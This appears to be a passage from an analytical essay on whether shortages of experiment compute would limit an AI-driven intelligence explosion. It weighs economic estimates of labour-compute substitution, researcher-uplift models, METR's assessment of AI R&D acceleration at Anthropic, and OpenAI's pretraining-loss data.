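The raw-compute version has better data, but if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. Its estimate of 2.58 for σ is also less robust than it looks. Using only data from 2020 onwards, the estimate fell to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so σ might well be 1 or lower. The estimate fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu counted better algorithms as a further fall in the price of compute, as Davidson's argument about experiments needing less compute implies they should.

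The near-frontier version has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact share matters little, but holding it constant means that the number of near-frontier experiments, the input whose effect they wanted to measure, never changes in their data. The estimate of zero therefore depends entirely on how the labs' headcounts moved with prices and the size of training runs. It is consistent with the sceptics' view, but it isn't much evidence that the view is correct.

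### Whether σ = 1 would be enough

If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but an explosion may still slow down, depending on the returns to research, r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles once. If labour is the only input that matters, progress accelerates when r is above 1. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI. They calculated that at these values, full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, but for simplicity they left out any bottleneck from compute or data.

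Ho and Whitfill had already considered compute, estimating that it takes about two thirds of what labs spend on research. If markets are competitive, its output elasticity should be about the same. Douglas's guess implies an elasticity of 0.70, which is almost the same figure reached by a very different method. If σ is 1 and only labour grows, r must be multiplied by labour's share of one third. All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates then fall below 1, too low to sustain an explosion. Even if labour and compute had equal weights, r would have to be above 2 for an explosion, and all of their central estimates are lower than that.

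The estimates of r are unreliable. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers, which misses ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields. Epoch AI had better data for the chess program Stockfish. It measured effort by the number of tests run on proposed changes, so its estimate already reflects experiments. That estimate was about 0.83, slightly below the threshold of 1 for an explosion, but it is uncertain enough that the true value could be above 1. Nobody knows how closely improving a chess program resembles improving a language model.

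Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, called the evidence on compute bottlenecks "mixed". They accepted Whitfill and Wu's conclusion that a software-driven explosion is not possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and agreed that more efficient algorithms alone would not solve this. But they considered it unknown whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, and they might learn to do it better or find methods that need less compute.

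*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI gradually taking over research tasks. In the model, an explosion requires AI to learn new tasks quickly enough and to need less and less compute for the tasks it can already do. The second requirement is harder to meet. Its central estimate is 1.07, where anything above 1 is enough, compared with 3.45 for the first. Both requirements were met in 49 per cent of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion.

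This model includes only the compute that the AI researchers run on, and Tadepalli says the model can't show whether a shortage of experiment compute would prevent an explosion. The estimate of 1.07 is so close to the threshold that even a mild shortage could stop one.

Ho and Whitfill think experiments are now the best way to make progress on the question. A lab could give its researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and see how much each discovers, or test whether algorithms that work in small models also work in large ones. Testing algorithms in the largest models takes as much compute as a frontier training run, so very few organisations could do it.

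## What measurements inside AI companies show

Without such an experiment, the best evidence comes from companies whose researchers already use AI heavily. If a shortage of compute cancelled most of the benefit of faster researchers, these companies' models should be improving only slightly faster than before. Checking this requires knowing how much faster the researchers work, how much faster the models improve, and how the researchers' speed should affect the models' improvement.

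### From faster researchers to faster progress

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its staff put their productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had kept from general release, at about four times. It did not explain exactly what this meant. Ryan Greenblatt worked out what a true fourfold researcher uplift would imply, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He took it to mean that Anthropic would get as much done without AI if its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. His model is:

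software progress = researcher uplift^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

This is the Cobb-Douglas form again, with a labour exponent of 0.55 instead of the 0.30 that Douglas's guess implies. If experiment compute stays the same, a fourfold uplift makes software progress 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Greenblatt attributed about two thirds of AI progress to software and one third to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not speed up. Overall progress is then ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75, times as fast. Doubling the overall rate would take an uplift of about 5.3 times.

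Greenblatt was unsure of the exponents and thought labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 were both somewhat plausible. At those values, a fourfold uplift would make overall progress 2.1 and 1.3 times as fast, respectively. Douglas's guess is therefore at the low end of the range Greenblatt found plausible. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it was seeing, which Greenblatt thought was far too high. Even with an exponent of 0.30, a fortyfold uplift would make overall progress about 2.3 times as fast.

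Greenblatt's best guess was that the uplift was about 1.55, not four, and he warned that people use "uplift" for very different things. Quadrupling the number of researchers helps much less than making each of them four times as fast. AI doing 90 per cent of the work is not a tenfold uplift either. Someone might need four times as long to repeat last week's work without AI, but without AI they might not have done most of that work.

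### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. In July, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate that gain, though some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

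Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped only with coding. In a Cobb-Douglas model of a researcher's day, eight times as much code then gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and a researcher's other work, from 0.5 to 2. If the two are complements, researchers spend less of their time coding as it gets faster, so AI must have made coding far more than eight times as fast and freed many hours for other work. If they are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, and a smaller speedup explains the same amount of code. This σ does not measure how easily labour can replace compute.

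The bigger uncertainty is how much the extra code is worth. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, programmers who could use AI wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task. Correcting for the middle estimate, 1.83, would reduce Kwa's uplift to about 2. Researchers also ask AI for code they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check, and he guessed that such code might be worth only 5 to 20 per cent as much as normal code. Some people may also do too much coding with AI because they enjoy it.

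On the other hand, AI probably helps with more than coding. If it made the rest of the job just 1.3 times as fast, the estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settled on about 2.5 from coding agents alone, which in Greenblatt's model makes overall progress about 1.4 times as fast.

Staff usually report larger gains. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR doubted even these smaller numbers. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had also found that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because it was small and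 its questions were too coarse.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment and published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

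METR measured progress using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Given all the uncertainty, METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

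When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that earlier scores for Anthropic's models might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. All these numbers come from well-specified tasks, and METR did not know how closely they track messier work.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Most of METR's reasons were in material that Anthropic removed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

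*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous blogger, suggests a cause of the faster progress other than AI doing research. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused the change. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but had a similar one in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. This fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025, but METR thought AI was the main reason progress was still fast a year after that. Outsiders can't check which explanation is right without the missing evidence.

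*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that METR also found no obvious bottleneck, in experiment compute or elsewhere, that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had removed the analysis behind this finding too. The finding is also a forecast about a company that keeps buying chips, so it can't show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

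Some staff did feel short of compute. One told METR they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", a remark quoted in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article. Another said people could now "spam 10 ideas" and see what worked. Anthropic had written that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses compute. These remarks are very close to what Douglas said about his own team in 2024. Since then, AI has taken over much of the engineering, and progress at Anthropic has sped up despite the reported shortage of compute.

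### Tenfold uplift or more chips

If AI alone has doubled the pace of progress, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the removed evidence, tried to estimate how much faster. AI doesn't speed up the growth of training compute, so software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. She used a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

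Cotra assumed that labour and experiment compute matter equally, which gives labour an exponent of 0.5. The uplift therefore has to be the square of the gain in software progress, or about 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She estimated that after several months it would have to be about 10. Anthropic staff say informally that they now get an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models.

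Cotra's figure depends on compute being an important input, because the more research relies on compute, the more uplift it takes to explain the same acceleration. Before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, doubling the pace of progress takes an uplift of 5.3 with Greenblatt's exponent and about 21 with Douglas's. So anyone who accepts both Douglas's guess and METR's central estimate has to believe that Anthropic's researchers have become extraordinarily fast, or that something else sped up too.

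Experiment compute is the obvious candidate. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. In Greenblatt's model, if extra compute always costs the same, a company should increase it by the same factor as the uplift. The two inputs then contribute in proportion to their exponents, 55 per cent from AI and 45 per cent from compute. This splits the 80 per cent that METR credited to AI into 44 per cent for AI and 36 per cent for compute. With Douglas's exponents, AI's share would fall from 44 to 24 per cent.

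If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's researchers also need much less uplift. When labour and compute grow by the same factor, software progress grows by that factor too. A 2.5-fold gain in software progress then takes an uplift of 2.5, which is Kwa's central estimate, and 2.5 times as much experiment compute as Anthropic would otherwise have had.

The weakest assumption is that extra compute always costs the same. Anthropic can buy more chips or take them from training runs and paying customers, and both options probably get more expensive the more it uses them. But according to Barlark, Tadepalli calculated that AI's share of the joint effect would reach 80 per cent only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. Anthropic may also have been slow to move its chips. That would bring AI's share to 80 per cent only if the company had made less than a third of the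 ideal adjustment after a year, which Tadepalli found hard to believe.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had produced more ideas worth testing, METR could reasonably credit AI with the whole effect. Tadepalli accepted that METR might have done this. But his division of the credit is more useful for working out what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because no extra chips would arrive.

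METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. Josh You reported in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has been growing about fourfold a year. Steady growth at that rate would not explain a change of pace, since compute was also growing quickly before October 2025. But the total doesn't show how much went to experiments, and that share may have risen.

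Anthropic has begun to publish information on how it divides its compute. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of that division, how much research AI does, and how well people oversee it. A single snapshot can't show whether experiments took a growing share of compute during the year METR studied, but regular figures that separated experiments from final training runs could. METR had planned to check a different division, between safety work and making models more capable, but Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic dropped the check midway through.

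### Can the data tell the exponents apart?

If the staff's figure of 12 were correct, it would give a rough test of Douglas's guess. His guess implies a labour exponent of 0.30, which would make software progress 12^0.30, or 2.1, times as fast and overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 would make software progress 3.9 times as fast and overall progress about 2.9 times as fast. METR's range of roughly 1.3 to 3 includes both figures for overall progress.

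None of these writers made this comparison. The table extends it to smaller uplifts, using Greenblatt's split of progress between software and training compute and assuming that experiment compute has grown no faster than before.

| Researcher uplift | Overall progress, labour exponent 0.30 | Overall progress, labour exponent 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8× (Kwa's simplest model) | 1.2× | 1.5× |
| 4× (March staff poll) | 1.3× | 1.8× |
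| 12× (informal staff reports) | 1.7× | 2.9× |

METR's central estimates imply that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. That fits an uplift of 12 with Douglas's exponent and an uplift of 4 with Greenblatt's equally well. The formula also ignores that ideas get harder to find. Accounting for this would lower the 2.9 and make the two exponents even harder to tell apart.

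A better measure of uplift would be more useful than another benchmark. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8x speedup. This method doesn't rely on people's impressions of their own productivity. But because it compares two AI models on a task with a clear goal, it doesn't measure the uplift over working without AI, or how much AI helps people choose what to test.

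### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

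The change is striking, but the loss curve doesn't show how much of it came from labour and how much from compute either. Larger training runs reduce loss, and so do better algorithms, which can come from faster researchers or from more experiments. A commenter in *gw's Shortform* (2026) thought the timing fitted an ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. The commenter did not claim to know this was true, but thought METR should have considered it.

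Pretraining loss also leaves out much recent progress. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and pointed out that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, so a company could greatly speed up its reinforcement learning research without changing its loss curve.
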